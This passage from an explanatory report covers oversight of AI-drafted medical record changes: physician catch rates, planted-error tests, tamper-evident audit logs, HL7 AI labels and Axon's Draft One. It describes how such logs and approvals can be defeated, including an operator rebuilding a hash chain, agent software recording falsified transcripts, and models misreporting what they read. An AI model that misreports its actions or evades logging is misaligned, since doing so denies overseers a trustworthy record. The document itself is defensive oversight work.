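If the assistant produces 200 drafts, 4% of them are wrong, and physicians catch 60% of the wrong ones, then 200 × 0.04 × 0.40 = 3.2 errors enter the record. The table uses the same eight wrong drafts and varies only the share caught. The coding figures are included to give a sense of scale and are not a forecast for physicians.

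| Share caught | Where the figure comes from | Errors entering the record |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | The clinic example | 3.2 |
| 33% | Physicians in Biro's simulation | 5.3 |
| 13.6% | Claude Code testers | 6.9 |
| 5% | The same testers after 50 or more prompts | 7.6 |

The share of errors physicians catch also depends on how many drafts they review. If the clinic doubled its drafts to 400 and tired physicians caught only 40% of the errors, 9.6 errors would get through, three times as many as before.

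An error should count as caught only if the reviewer corrects it. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food-benefit cases, treats finding an error and fixing it as separate steps. If reviewers notice 80% of errors and correct 80% of those, they catch 64% of all errors.

The error rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues checked 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3%. When they reviewed a sample again under different standards, the share of notes with a failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A clinic that counts every missing detail as an error will get a very different result from one that counts only wrong doses. Each clinic should therefore use the same definition to measure its error rate and the share of errors its reviewers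 catch.

### Measuring the share caught

The clinic can't determine from approval rates how many errors its physicians miss. To measure that, it can plant known errors in a copy of its record system that has no connection to the live medication list or the pharmacy. Checking whether the software refuses an unapproved write requires a separate test.

1. Prepare ordinary drafts from invented or suitably protected patient data.
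2. Add errors of several kinds, such as another patient's blood pressure, an outdated kidney result or a missing report of fainting.
3. Have a second clinician confirm that each planted error is really an error and that the other drafts are sound.
4. Mix the drafts and give them to physicians in sessions of normal length, without saying which are wrong.
5. Count an error as caught only if the physician corrects it or rejects the draft because of it.
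6. Count the correct drafts that physicians wrongly reject.

The third step matters most for omissions. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

The sixth step is included because a physician who rejects everything would catch every error. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly disputed 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest. A clinic that planted only absurd doses such as 200 mg would therefore overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch.

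If physicians catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 46% to 72%. At those rates, they would miss between 2.2 and 4.3 of the eight wrong drafts on average. If they catch 120 of 200, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. These intervals treat each decision as independent. If five physicians review ten errors each and one is much less careful than the others, the true uncertainty is wider, and the average hides that physician's lower catch rate.

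Physicians who know about the exercise may also read more carefully than usual, so the clinic should repeat it at busy times.

### Remedies and their evidence

A clinic can start reducing the number of reviews by not producing drafts that nobody needs. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined a New York health system whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that received no response. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts. In coding, Anthropic let commands run without approval inside a sandbox (a walled-off environment), which cut approval prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*.

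However, fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested standing rules that users wrote in advance. People with such rules saw fewer prompts about actions that exceeded the task, but they approved more of those actions. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 such actions that ran. Cutting the number of reviews helps only if the physician spends the saved time on the remaining ones.

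Reviewers could also look first where errors are most common. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that AI notes most often left out patients' social circumstances, normal findings and symptoms they had reported. It suggests that clinicians concentrate on these, but error counts alone can't show whether that would help them catch a larger share of errors. For lisinopril, the physician might first check for dizziness or fainting.

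**Changes and sources.** To judge a change, reviewers need to see both the change and the evidence for it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. This supports showing the physician both doses and the evidence, as the clinic's approval screen does.

An explanation from the assistant is less useful than the evidence. The physician needs the potassium result and its date more than a paragraph on why 20 mg is reasonable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier.

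*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes adding deliberate friction to approvals and monitoring for low-quality ones. Friction such as a forced wait might only annoy people. A timer could flag a physician who accepts 40 dose changes in two minutes, and the clinic could then run a planted-error test. But a long reading time shouldn't count as proof of review, because the timer wouldn't show whether the physician was reading carefully or had left the screen open during a phone call.

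Taylor and colleagues suggest watching for changes in how often physicians edit heavily or not at all. This method has the same weakness, since fewer edits could mean either a better AI or a less attentive physician.

**Second reviewers.** Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if reviewers made mistakes independently, because they tend to miss the same things. Two physicians who each caught 60% of errors independently would together catch 84%, letting through 1.3 of the eight errors instead of 3.2. In Biro's experiment, at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each flawed draft, so two chosen at random would both have missed it at least 41% of the time. A second reviewer may also be less careful because someone else has already checked, especially if the first decision is visible.

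A second reviewer doesn't have to be human. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. AI-supported reading detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, with 44% less reading work. This is strong evidence for one well-defined image task, but it doesn't show that a language model can replace a second physician in checking dose changes.

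Automatic pre-checks with fixed rules can reliably stop a 200 mg dose before anyone sees it, but missing facts are harder to detect. Fox and colleagues got the best results by having software list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes that had an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

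False alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare. If all eight wrong drafts among the clinic's 200 contained omissions, the second version would flag about three of them, along with 12 correct drafts. Physicians who found nothing wrong in four out of five flagged drafts might soon stop taking the flags seriously.

Reviewers might also trust an unflagged draft too much. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns that an AI checker may share the errors of the AI it evaluates. In the food-benefit simulation, when the AI's detection rate fell to 60%, reviewing only the cases it flagged met the error target in 17 jurisdictions, while adding ordinary review of other cases met it in 25. A clinic that adds a pre-check should therefore keep reviewing the drafts it doesn't flag.

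General training in AI is a weak safeguard by itself. In a trial Sánchez describes, wrong advice from a model still misled physicians who had taken such training. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI, so they stay alert and keep the skills they need to judge its output.

### Whether approval mainly shifts blame

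Critics of human approval can argue that it mainly provides someone to blame. The hospital chooses the software, the number of drafts and the minutes available for each, but the physician signs the entry. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that early assessments of GPT-4 in medicine left responsibility for verification "entirely with the clinician". If physicians catch only 10% of errors, more than seven of the eight wrong drafts enter the record with a physician's signature. Later readers may trust these entries more than unreviewed drafts because the signature makes them look checked.

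One reply is that even imperfect review prevents harm. A physician who catches 60% of errors stops almost five of the eight. The physician can also ask the patient a question, notice something that isn't in the chart, and refuse to approve the entry. If a wrong dose harms a patient, the patient can ask an identifiable person about it, which is harder to do when software acted alone.

This reply works only where the reviewer has the time, information and authority to say no. Utah's draft law reflects part of the objection, since it would not count review by an overloaded or poorly informed clinician. The clinic can go further by making management, not individual physicians, responsible for the measured share of errors that physicians catch. If physicians catch 10% of planted errors, the clinic should shorten the review queue or have them write dose changes themselves until it can show that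 review works.

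## Recording every write in a log that shows tampering

Suppose the physician misses a wrong dose, and three months after the change to 20 mg, the patient faints. To find out why the dose went up, the clinic needs to know what the assistant had read, which model it was running, what the physician saw, and whether the dose written to the medication list was the one the physician approved. The list's history shows only that the write service's account replaced 10 mg with 20 mg at 14:06.

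### What the log should contain

| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| AI system and model version | Whether the vendor changed the model shortly before the error |
| Person it acted for | Who opened the assistant, and so whose access it was using |
| Inputs read | Whether it had the latest potassium result |
| Draft | What it proposed before anyone edited the proposal |
| Approval record | Who accepted what, on what evidence |
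| Old and new values | What changed, and what to restore |
| Time and outcome | Whether the change reached the list, and when |

The clinic's software records the lisinopril change in two entries, one before the write and one after it:

```
entry 48213    14:06:08   decision
AI system      chart assistant 2.4, model build 0917
acting for     D-14, physician
inputs read    order MR-552 version 3
               3 evidence files       hash e05b…31f8
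draft          20 mg once daily       hash 7c1e…a94d
approval       AP-2207, D-14, accepted 14:06
old value      10 mg once daily (version 3)
new value      20 mg once daily

entry 48214    14:06:09   result of entry 48213
outcome        saved as version 4, read back, matches
```

The program that calls the model should supply the log's list of inputs because, as Shah and Kathrotia note, a model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

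*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a similar set of fields and adds one for work that another agent requested. The paper leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because it varies between models and versions, and partly because some providers forbid customers to log it.

The log also needs the exact values in each request. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews a draft internet standard from September 2026. The standard's minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not details such as an email's recipient. A clinic that logged only those fields could show that someone changed a lisinopril order, but not the new dose.

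### Saving the decision first

The order of the two entries matters because a computer can crash at any moment.

| Order of events | What a crash in the middle leaves behind |
|---|---|
| Change the dose, then log it | 20 mg on the list and nothing in the log |
| Log the change as done, then make it | A logged change that never happened |
| Log the decision, change the dose, then log the result | A decision with no result |

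The last sequence is the safest because the gap is visible. When the write service restarts, it can look for decisions that have no result, check the order's version as it would after a lost reply, and log what happened.

A decision should count as logged only once its entry is on disk. Databases can be set to report a save slightly before the data reaches disk, which makes them faster but risks losing entries. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, measured this risk on a service that decides whether AI agents may make particular tool calls. The service saves each decision before it answers, and returns no decision if it can't save one. Across 70 runs with 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze or disconnected parts of the system, or filled its storage. Every decision a client received was in the log.

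Shaw then switched the database to early reporting. Over five runs, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received. The logs still passed their tamper checks, because the surviving entries were intact. If one of those decisions had allowed a dose change, the patient would have been on 20 mg with no record of who approved it.

Saving the log entry first creates a milder problem. In the main tests, 287 requests got no answer although the service had logged a decision, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the client had stopped waiting. A logged decision therefore doesn't prove that the action took place, so the clinic needs the second entry.

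The safer order also takes time. Saving the entry used about 45% of the server's time per decision, and one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. At that rate, a clinic's 200 drafts a day would take under four seconds. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and didn't test a power cut. The product's default setting is unsuitable for dose changes because it lets an action run when no decision arrives and only records that the decision is missing. *Janus* (Arslan, 2026) describes another system that enforces the safer order.

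### How a hash chain works

A hash chain links each log entry to the one before it. The software joins the previous hash to the new entry and hashes the result:

```
h(n) = H( h(n−1) || entry n )
```

H is a hash function such as SHA-256, and || means "joined to". Here are three entries with made-up, shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant proposes 20 mg | `5a0c` |
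| 2 | D-14 approves 20 mg | `c7f1` |
| 3 | Write service saves version 4 | `19be` |

If someone later changes entry 2 to name a different physician, D-09, recalculating its hash gives, say, `88d3` instead of the stored `c7f1`. If that person also replaces the stored hash, the hash of entry 3 no longer matches, because `19be` was calculated from `c7f1`. To hide the change, they have to recalculate the hashes of entry 3 and every entry after it.

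Anyone who can write to the whole log can rebuild it, because calculating a hash requires no secret. The prototype in *Agent Flight Recorder* took about 48 microseconds to record an entry, and at that speed rebuilding a million entries would take about 48 seconds.

A chain can also miss tampering at its end. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Each entry in their design holds the hash of the one before it, so the chain exposed the tampering at nine positions but missed it at the last, where there was no later hash to check against. Shaw's seven lost decisions went unnoticed for the same reason.

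### Proving that one entry is in the log

Suppose an inspector wants proof that entry 48213 belongs to a log of a million entries. With a simple chain, the clinic would have to supply the later entries too, including those about other patients. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs together, until a single hash remains at the top:

```
              root
            /      \
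          A          B
        /   \      /   \
      a1     a2  a3     a4
      |      |   |      |
      1      2   3      4     (entries)
```

To check entry 2, the inspector needs only the entry and the hashes a1 and B. The inspector hashes entry 2 to get a2, combines a1 and a2 to get A, and combines A and B to get the root. If the result matches a root that the clinic handed over earlier, entry 2 was in the log at that time. The list of extra hashes, here a1 and B, is called an inclusion proof.

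*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, defines the method for public logs of website certificates. The method puts one byte in front of the data when hashing a log entry and a different byte when hashing a pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

A log of four entries needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. An earlier tree design, cited in *Right to History* (2026), needed about 3 KB for a log of 80 million events.

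A related calculation, the consistency proof, shows that today's tree contains last month's tree unchanged, using at most 21 hashes for a million entries. But the clinic supplies the root that both proofs start from, and Laurie and colleagues warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. The clinic could keep one tree for the inspector and another for the patient's lawyer, and both would pass every check.

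### Why "immutable" is usually the wrong word

Most of the protections on such logs only make a change detectable, and only if somebody checks, although vendors often call the logs immutable.

| Protection | Someone edits an old entry | Someone removes the newest entries | The operator rewrites the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Prevents it until the retention period ends | Prevents it | Protects the original, but the operator could fill a second store and present that one |
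| Hash chain | Detects it unless they rebuild the later hashes | No protection | No protection |
| Signatures | Detects it if they lack the signing key | Detects it only if the operator also signs the log's length | No protection, because the operator holds the key |
| Outside witness | Detects it for entries already covered | Detects it for entries already covered | Detects it for entries already covered |

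Of these, only write-once storage prevents changes, and only if no administrator can turn the protection off.

An outside witness is someone beyond the clinic's control who holds a copy of the latest hash. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a service that authorises agents' tool calls, acknowledges that an administrator could rewrite the service's entire hash-chained log and that only an outside copy of the latest hash would expose it. *Agent Flight Recorder* supports this with a test that built a second, false version of a log. Neither the chain nor the Merkle tree exposed the false version at any of ten positions, but comparing the Merkle roots with copies on a public blockchain exposed it every time.

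A clinic can keep a tamper-evident log without a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for an internal audit, and suggest a public log or a timestamping service when the parties have agreed on an auditor. A timestamping service signs a hash together with the date, without receiving the entries themselves. Racioppi proposes using one officially qualified under EU law, so that courts would presume the stamped records to be intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues reserve the blockchain for disputes between organisations that never agreed on a neutral party, and estimate its cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network.

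The witness protects only entries covered by a hash it has already received. If the clinic sends its latest hash at midnight, an administrator can rewrite the day's entries undetected until then.

### Events that never reached the log

None of these protections helps if an entry was never written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, made the coding agent aider keep a false record as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

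Even without sabotage, the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs. When a model sent several tool calls at once, or a call with an invalid value, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Comparing records with a second log, kept outside the agent's software, exposed tampering much better than careful reading did. Dai and colleagues subtly altered 115 records. The AI reader that best distinguished altered records from originals detected 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Panels of three people detected 37% of the alterations. In one set of runs, the comparison with a second log exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. All the records came from coding tasks, but the comparison would work for any system that has two independent records.

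The clinic's health-record server already keeps every version of an order, so it can serve as a second record. Each night, a program could check that every dose change on the server has a log entry and that every logged change exists on the server. A change with no log entry suggests that something bypassed the approval gate. The check is weaker if one administrator controls both systems.

Racioppi writes that an auditor could use Mandato's log to confirm that nothing is missing, but Zhao offers a short proof that a log alone can't show this. Suppose the operator's log is identical in two histories, but in one of them the agent also took a forbidden action that the operator left out. Every signature and hash checks out in both, so no test of the log can tell them apart. Racioppi's proxy makes omissions harder because the tool servers accept calls only through it, but the operator runs the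 proxy. Zhao's argument is stronger for any log that the operator alone controls.

### What tool-call logs leave out

A log can contain every tool call and still not explain a decision. Suppose a physician starts a session by telling the assistant not to raise doses for anyone who reports dizziness. The software later condenses the session to save space, and the summary omits the instruction. The assistant then proposes 20 mg for a dizzy patient. An ordinary log would show that the assistant read the chart and saved a draft, but it would not show the lost instruction.

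Shah and Kathrotia argue that software should create a record whenever information moves between the parts of an agent system. They identify eight such moves, including tool calls. Ordinary logs tend to miss four that are relevant to the clinic.

| Move | What can go wrong | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Condensing a session | An instruction disappears | Instructions before and after, with a link to the full text |
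| Merging saved notes | A patient's guess turns into a fact | The source of each note and how far to trust it |
| Handing work to another agent | The second agent gets the wrong chart or too much access | The task, data and permissions passed on, and the result |
| Undoing a step | Discarded text still influences the model | Which saved state the software restored, and whether the model's server cleared its memory |

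They cite evidence that these failures occur. In one study, 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model dropped the limits on a claim's use when merging notes. In another, the server kept text from a cancelled step, and that text changed a later decision in 25 of 63 cases.

The records were tested on 240 multi-step runs, half with a planted fault. A log containing only tool calls revealed 16.7% of the faults. A widely used tracing format revealed 23.3% but raised false alarms on 35% of the clean runs. The full records revealed 98.3% with no false alarms. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, investigators could trace only 48.3% of the faults to the right step.

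Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so the 98.3% is weak evidence of how well the records would catch faults nobody has thought of. The runs were also artificial. The low score for tool-call logs is more informative, because those logs had no field for a dropped instruction. The design assumes an honest operator, so the clinic would still need an outside witness.

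### What the rules require

21 CFR 11.10(e) requires US drug makers and other FDA-regulated firms to use "secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails" to record actions that create, modify or delete electronic records. Firms must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA review and copy it (eCFR).

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, applies to the clinic. The law's audit-controls standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems containing electronic patient data, but it doesn't specify which fields a log must include.

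Securities brokers have a choice under SEC Rule 17a-4(f). eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* sets out the two options:

- Keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion, with enough detail to re-create the original record.
- Keep the records only in a format that nobody can rewrite or erase.

Brokers used to be allowed to keep electronic records only in write-once storage. The option to use an audit trail instead took effect on 3 January 2023, according to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule Amendments* (2023). WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains that this option covers the records brokers must keep, but not the drafts behind them. A broker could therefore comply without being able to show what an AI system first proposed.

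Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically for as long as they are in use. An amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed this requirement along with Article 14. Logging becomes compulsory on 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Zhao found two technical standards on AI logging close to completion in September 2026.

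None of these four rules requires a hash chain or an outside witness, so a clinic or firm that adopts either does more than the law requires. The older rules were also written for human users. The SEC's option, for example, requires a record of the identity of the "individual" who changed a record, where applicable. Logging both the AI system and the person it acted for satisfies that wording and is more useful to an investigator than logging the person alone.

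### Privacy and deletion

A log that nobody can erase may conflict with a patient's right to have data deleted. European data-protection law grants that right, with exceptions for records that an organisation must keep by law. The patient's chart will often be exempt, but an extra copy in a log might not be, especially once the retention period has passed.

Systems usually keep patient data out of the chain, which holds only hashes. The software encrypts the content and stores it elsewhere. To delete an entry, the clinic destroys the content or its encryption key and leaves the hash in place, so the chain still passes its checks. Kodathala's system does this by clearing the encrypted content without removing any rows.

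In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But the software derives those keys from a master key for the whole batch, and anyone who holds the master key can recreate a deleted event key. Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that destroying keys always satisfies European law.

A plain hash can also reveal the value it is meant to hide. Lisinopril comes in only a few strengths, so an employee could hash "10 mg once daily", "20 mg once daily" and so on, and see which result matches the hash in the log. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for short identifiers. Nobody can test guesses against a keyed hash without the secret key.

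If the clinic deletes entry 48213 by destroying its key, the log will still prove that the entry existed, but nobody will be able to read which physician approved the dose.

### Storage costs and logs nobody reads

Text records take up little space, averaging 524 bytes in Shah and Kathrotia's test. If the clinic's 200 daily drafts each produced 20 records, the log would grow by about 2 MB a day, or under 1 GB a year. The saved evidence would take more space, and screenshots far more. For an agent that works by looking at a screen, the images from a thousand steps can take up hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. To save space, the clinic could keep only the part of the screen that shows the dose.

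A bigger problem is that many organisations keep logs without using them. In *What 21 CFR Part 11 §11.10(e) Actually Requires of an Audit Trail*, Buta describes firms that record who changed what and when, and consider that enough to comply with the FDA's rule. HIPAA's standard requires organisations to examine activity as well as record it.

Nobody can read thousands of entries a day, so software has to find the few that need attention. The clinic's nightly program could alert staff to a dose change without an approval, a decision that still has no result after ten minutes, a gap in the entry numbers, or a hash that doesn't match the witness's copy. A named person would then have to investigate each alert.

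Clearly separated fields make these searches much more accurate. In one simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain text log for the safety check that had examined a harmful action. The search returned 79 matches, but only one was relevant. A search of the structured log returned only the relevant match. Missing fields also cause false alarms. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, an automatic monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs because the logs it checked had no timestamps and few approvals.

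## Labelling what AI wrote

If the patient moves away, the next doctor receives the medication list but not the clinic's log, so they see lisinopril 20 mg and have no reason to suspect that software proposed it. An attribution label is transferred with the entry. It can include up to three facts, though many labels include only the first.

| Fact | For the lisinopril entry |
|---|---|
| AI was involved | Yes |
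| Which parts AI wrote | The dose, but not the drug or the frequency |
| Who reviewed those parts | D-14, the physician, at 14:06 |

With only the first fact, the next doctor can't tell a dose that a physician checked from one that nobody checked. The facts can also go out of date at different times. If someone changes the dose next month, the review at 14:06 doesn't cover the new dose.

### HL7's code for AI-influenced data

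HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a draft guide to marking AI's part in health data. It offers two ways to do this, a short code inside the record and a separate provenance record with the details.

The code is AIAST, for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". It is stored with a record's security labels because HL7 treats the trustworthiness of data as part of security. These labels are in the same place in every type of FHIR record, so a program can find the code without a second query.

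Under the current text, software must add the code AIAST to any record that AI influenced, even if AI changed only one field. The code doesn't show how much AI wrote or whether a clinician reviewed it. The software can also label individual fields, which HL7 calls elements. When it does, it adds a second code, PROCESSINLINE, at the top of the record so that other programs check for labels further down.

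The physician wrote the original lisinopril order and the assistant proposed only the new dose, so the clinic labels the record and the dose field:

```
"resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
"id": "MR-552",
"meta": { "security": [ {"code": "AIAST"}, {"code": "PROCESSINLINE"} ] },
...
"doseQuantity": {
  "extension": [ { "url": "extension-inline-sec-label",
                   "valueCoding": {"code": "AIAST"} } ],
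  "value": 20, "unit": "mg"
}
```

This version is shortened. A real entry also gives the official list from which each code comes, and the full address of the extension.

The clinic shouldn't assume that a label on someone else's record means AI wrote all of it. HL7 once defined the record-level label as covering the whole record, but under the current requirements it covers at least part. The guide's page of examples still describes one labelled observation as produced entirely by AI.

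HL7 also defines AI broadly, as "any computer-based logic" that might affect confidence in the data. A hospital that took this literally might have to label much of what its laboratory software produces, and readers would learn very little from a label that appeared on nearly everything.

### The provenance record and the device entry

A provenance record can hold all three facts. For the dose change it might contain:

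```
target     order MR-552, dose field
occurred   14:06
reason     AIAST
agent      chart assistant 2.4, model build 0917   (author)
agent      D-14, physician                         (verifier)
entity     order MR-552 version 3
entity     3 evidence files
entity     the prompt
```

The provenance record overlaps with the clinic's audit trail, but the two differ in scope. In HL7's example, an AI system searches a patient's full history. The audit trail records the whole search, while the provenance record lists only the information that went into the entry.

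The first agent line points to a device entry. HL7 adapted FHIR's existing format for medical equipment to describe AI systems. The entry gives the system's manufacturer and version, and can link to a model card, a document that describes aspects of the model such as its training data.

American clinics may now find it harder to get the facts for a model card. From January 2025, federally certified health-record software that offered a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, including its known risks and how well it performed. A rule finalized on 26 October 2026 removed that duty, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). A clinic can still ask for the same facts in its contract.

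The device entry lets the clinic trace a faulty model's output. Suppose the vendor discovers that build 0917 sometimes misreads kidney results. The clinic can search for every provenance record that names that build and get a list of entries to check. Some of those entries will be correct, because the search returns everything the build contributed to, not just its errors. The clinic also needs a new device entry for each new model or configuration, or the search will return the output of every version the clinic has used.

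A similar search finds entries based on a bad input, such as a fax with another patient's potassium result. It works best if the clinic stores the fax as a separate document and links each provenance record to it. If each record holds its own copy instead, the clinic has to look through the records one by one.

HL7 makes the provenance record optional, however. The AIAST label alone doesn't identify a model, so a clinic that wants to trace faults has to require provenance records in its own policy. A missing provenance record also doesn't show that AI wasn't involved.

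The missing facts matter when software filters records by label. HL7 suggests that a program recommending medicines might exclude AI-influenced data. That could be dangerous on a medication list, because the patient is taking 20 mg no matter who proposed the dose, and a program that skipped the labelled order could miss an interaction with a new drug. The program needs a record that a physician approved the order, which AIAST doesn't provide.

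### Ballot status and early use

HL7 had not finished the guide as of late November 2026. A blog post from 10 December 2025, *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), announced that HL7's members would soon vote on the guide and that developers would test it in January. HL7 noted on the ballot version that it had not yet published an official version. The working copy of 22 November 2026 is labelled "STU 1", the first standard for trial use, but HL7 still describes it as "not an authorized publication".

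The main change since the ballot is that HL7's list of changes now makes the AIAST label compulsory. HL7 also removed some experimental codes that would have given more context than AIAST does. An earlier draft left the label optional, saying that labels "may have adverse effects" in some settings, but didn't specify which effects. The question was still open in August 2026. John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, argued in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) that without a compulsory label, software would always have to look for provenance records.

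Two German medical practices with about ten doctors already use the draft. Malte Sussdorff, who built their system, told the same meeting that it turns speech into text, removes identifying details, and has a language model suggest entries. He said a doctor approves the entries before the software saves them with a provenance record. During the meeting, he decided to add the AIAST label too. The label will control a small "AI assisted" tag beside each affected field, and a doctor who clicks the tag will see the provenance record.

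Fitting the guide into the product took about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of programming. That is encouragingly little work, but Sussdorff controls the whole system, from the microphone to the screen. A clinic that buys its record system from one company and its assistant from another would need both companies to cooperate.

### When people and AI both write an entry

If the assistant drafts a six-sentence paragraph for the visit note and the physician rewrites three of the sentences, the clinic should keep the label. A field label covers the whole paragraph and can't show which sentences the physician rewrote, so the clinic should also store the AI's draft beside the signed text for anyone to compare.

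HL7 doesn't specify how much of a draft a person must rewrite before the label may come off. An earlier post about the project, *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), distinguished data that AI wrote, data that AI suggested and a person approved, and data that a person wrote with AI's help. The AIAST label covers all three. If the physician rejects the draft and starts again from an empty field, I would leave the label off, although HL7's phrase "in any way" could cover a physician who had only read the draft.

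Dictation software can write "fifty milligrams" when a physician says "fifteen", so the reader needs to know that software transcribed the entry, even though it composed nothing. HL7's code list includes DICTAST for dictated data, but the guide leaves it out. The clinic could use DICTAST for plain transcription and add AIAST if software rephrases the words or turns them into structured entries.

When one AI system transcribes speech and another extracts a dose from the transcript, each step needs its own record. The guide doesn't cover this case. Sussdorff's team handles it by saving the transcript separately, with a dictation label and its own provenance record, before the second system processes it.

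When a nurse copies an AI-written paragraph into a referral letter, the AI label is not copied with it, because the label is attached to the original record rather than to the text. The record software should label the new note when the text is pasted and link it to the original. If the software can't detect pasting, the nurse has to label the whole note by hand. HL7 leaves it to the system that produces a record to determine whether AI was involved, but that system may have no information about where pasted text came from.

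**Exporting an entry can remove its AI label.** The guide covers only FHIR and doesn't yet support two older HL7 formats that hospitals still use, CDA and version 2. A printout has no place for hidden codes. Before exporting an entry in another format, the clinic should write the label into the visible text, for example "Dose proposed by AI, approved by D-14". It should also test the export by reading the file back on the receiving side. The receiving clinic shouldn't treat an unlabelled entry as proof that a person wrote it.

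The lisinopril order is an example of a human-written entry changed by AI. The clinic labels version 4 and its dose field, and leaves version 3 unlabelled in the history. HL7 requires only the record-level label here, so another clinic might not show readers which field AI changed.

People also overwrite values that AI wrote. Next month, for example, the physician might set the dose back to 10 mg without consulting the assistant. HL7's requirements don't specify when a clinic may remove a label. The clinic could remove it once no AI-written field remains, because the history still holds version 4 with its label. Keeping the label would be the more cautious reading of the guide, but it would attribute to AI a decision that the physician made alone.

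### Police reports and Draft One

When police use AI to draft reports, it can become impossible to reconstruct who wrote what. Draft One, a product of the US company Axon, writes a report from the audio of an officer's body-worn camera and leaves bracketed gaps for facts the audio didn't supply. The officer fills in the gaps, corrects the text, signs a statement that Draft One generated the report, and pastes the report into the police force's own record system.

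The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, investigated Draft One in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. It found that the product didn't save its first draft or any later version. Once an officer closed the window, the only way to tell which sentences the AI had written was to rely on the officer's memory.

Axon had chosen this design. At a public discussion, its product manager for generative AI said that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and prosecutors' offices. Another Axon manager argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. EFF replied that a draft written in a word processor contains one person's thinking, while a Draft One report mixes the work of two parties.

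EFF was particularly concerned about testimony. If an officer's evidence in court contradicts the written report, the officer could blame the AI for the contradictory passage, and EFF pointed out that the missing draft would make this hard to disprove. An honest officer also couldn't prove that the software had introduced a mistake.

Axon did keep logs of when an officer requested a draft, signed the statement or changed the settings, but they didn't record what the draft contained. EFF also found no way to export a list of everyone who had used the product. In a published response to questions about Draft One, Axon maintained that its safeguards "make its use visible at every stage". The logs support that claim about use, but EFF's complaint was that they don't show whether the officer or the AI wrote a given passage.

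Comparing drafts with finished reports was technically possible. A document by Axon (2025) describes an analysis in which a language model made this comparison, and Axon stored the results.

Even a simple label can make AI-written reports easier to find, as two police forces' replies to records requests show. The Lafayette police in Indiana, who didn't require a notice in the report, told EFF that they couldn't list their Draft One reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, which required a notice, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months.

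### What California's SB 524 requires

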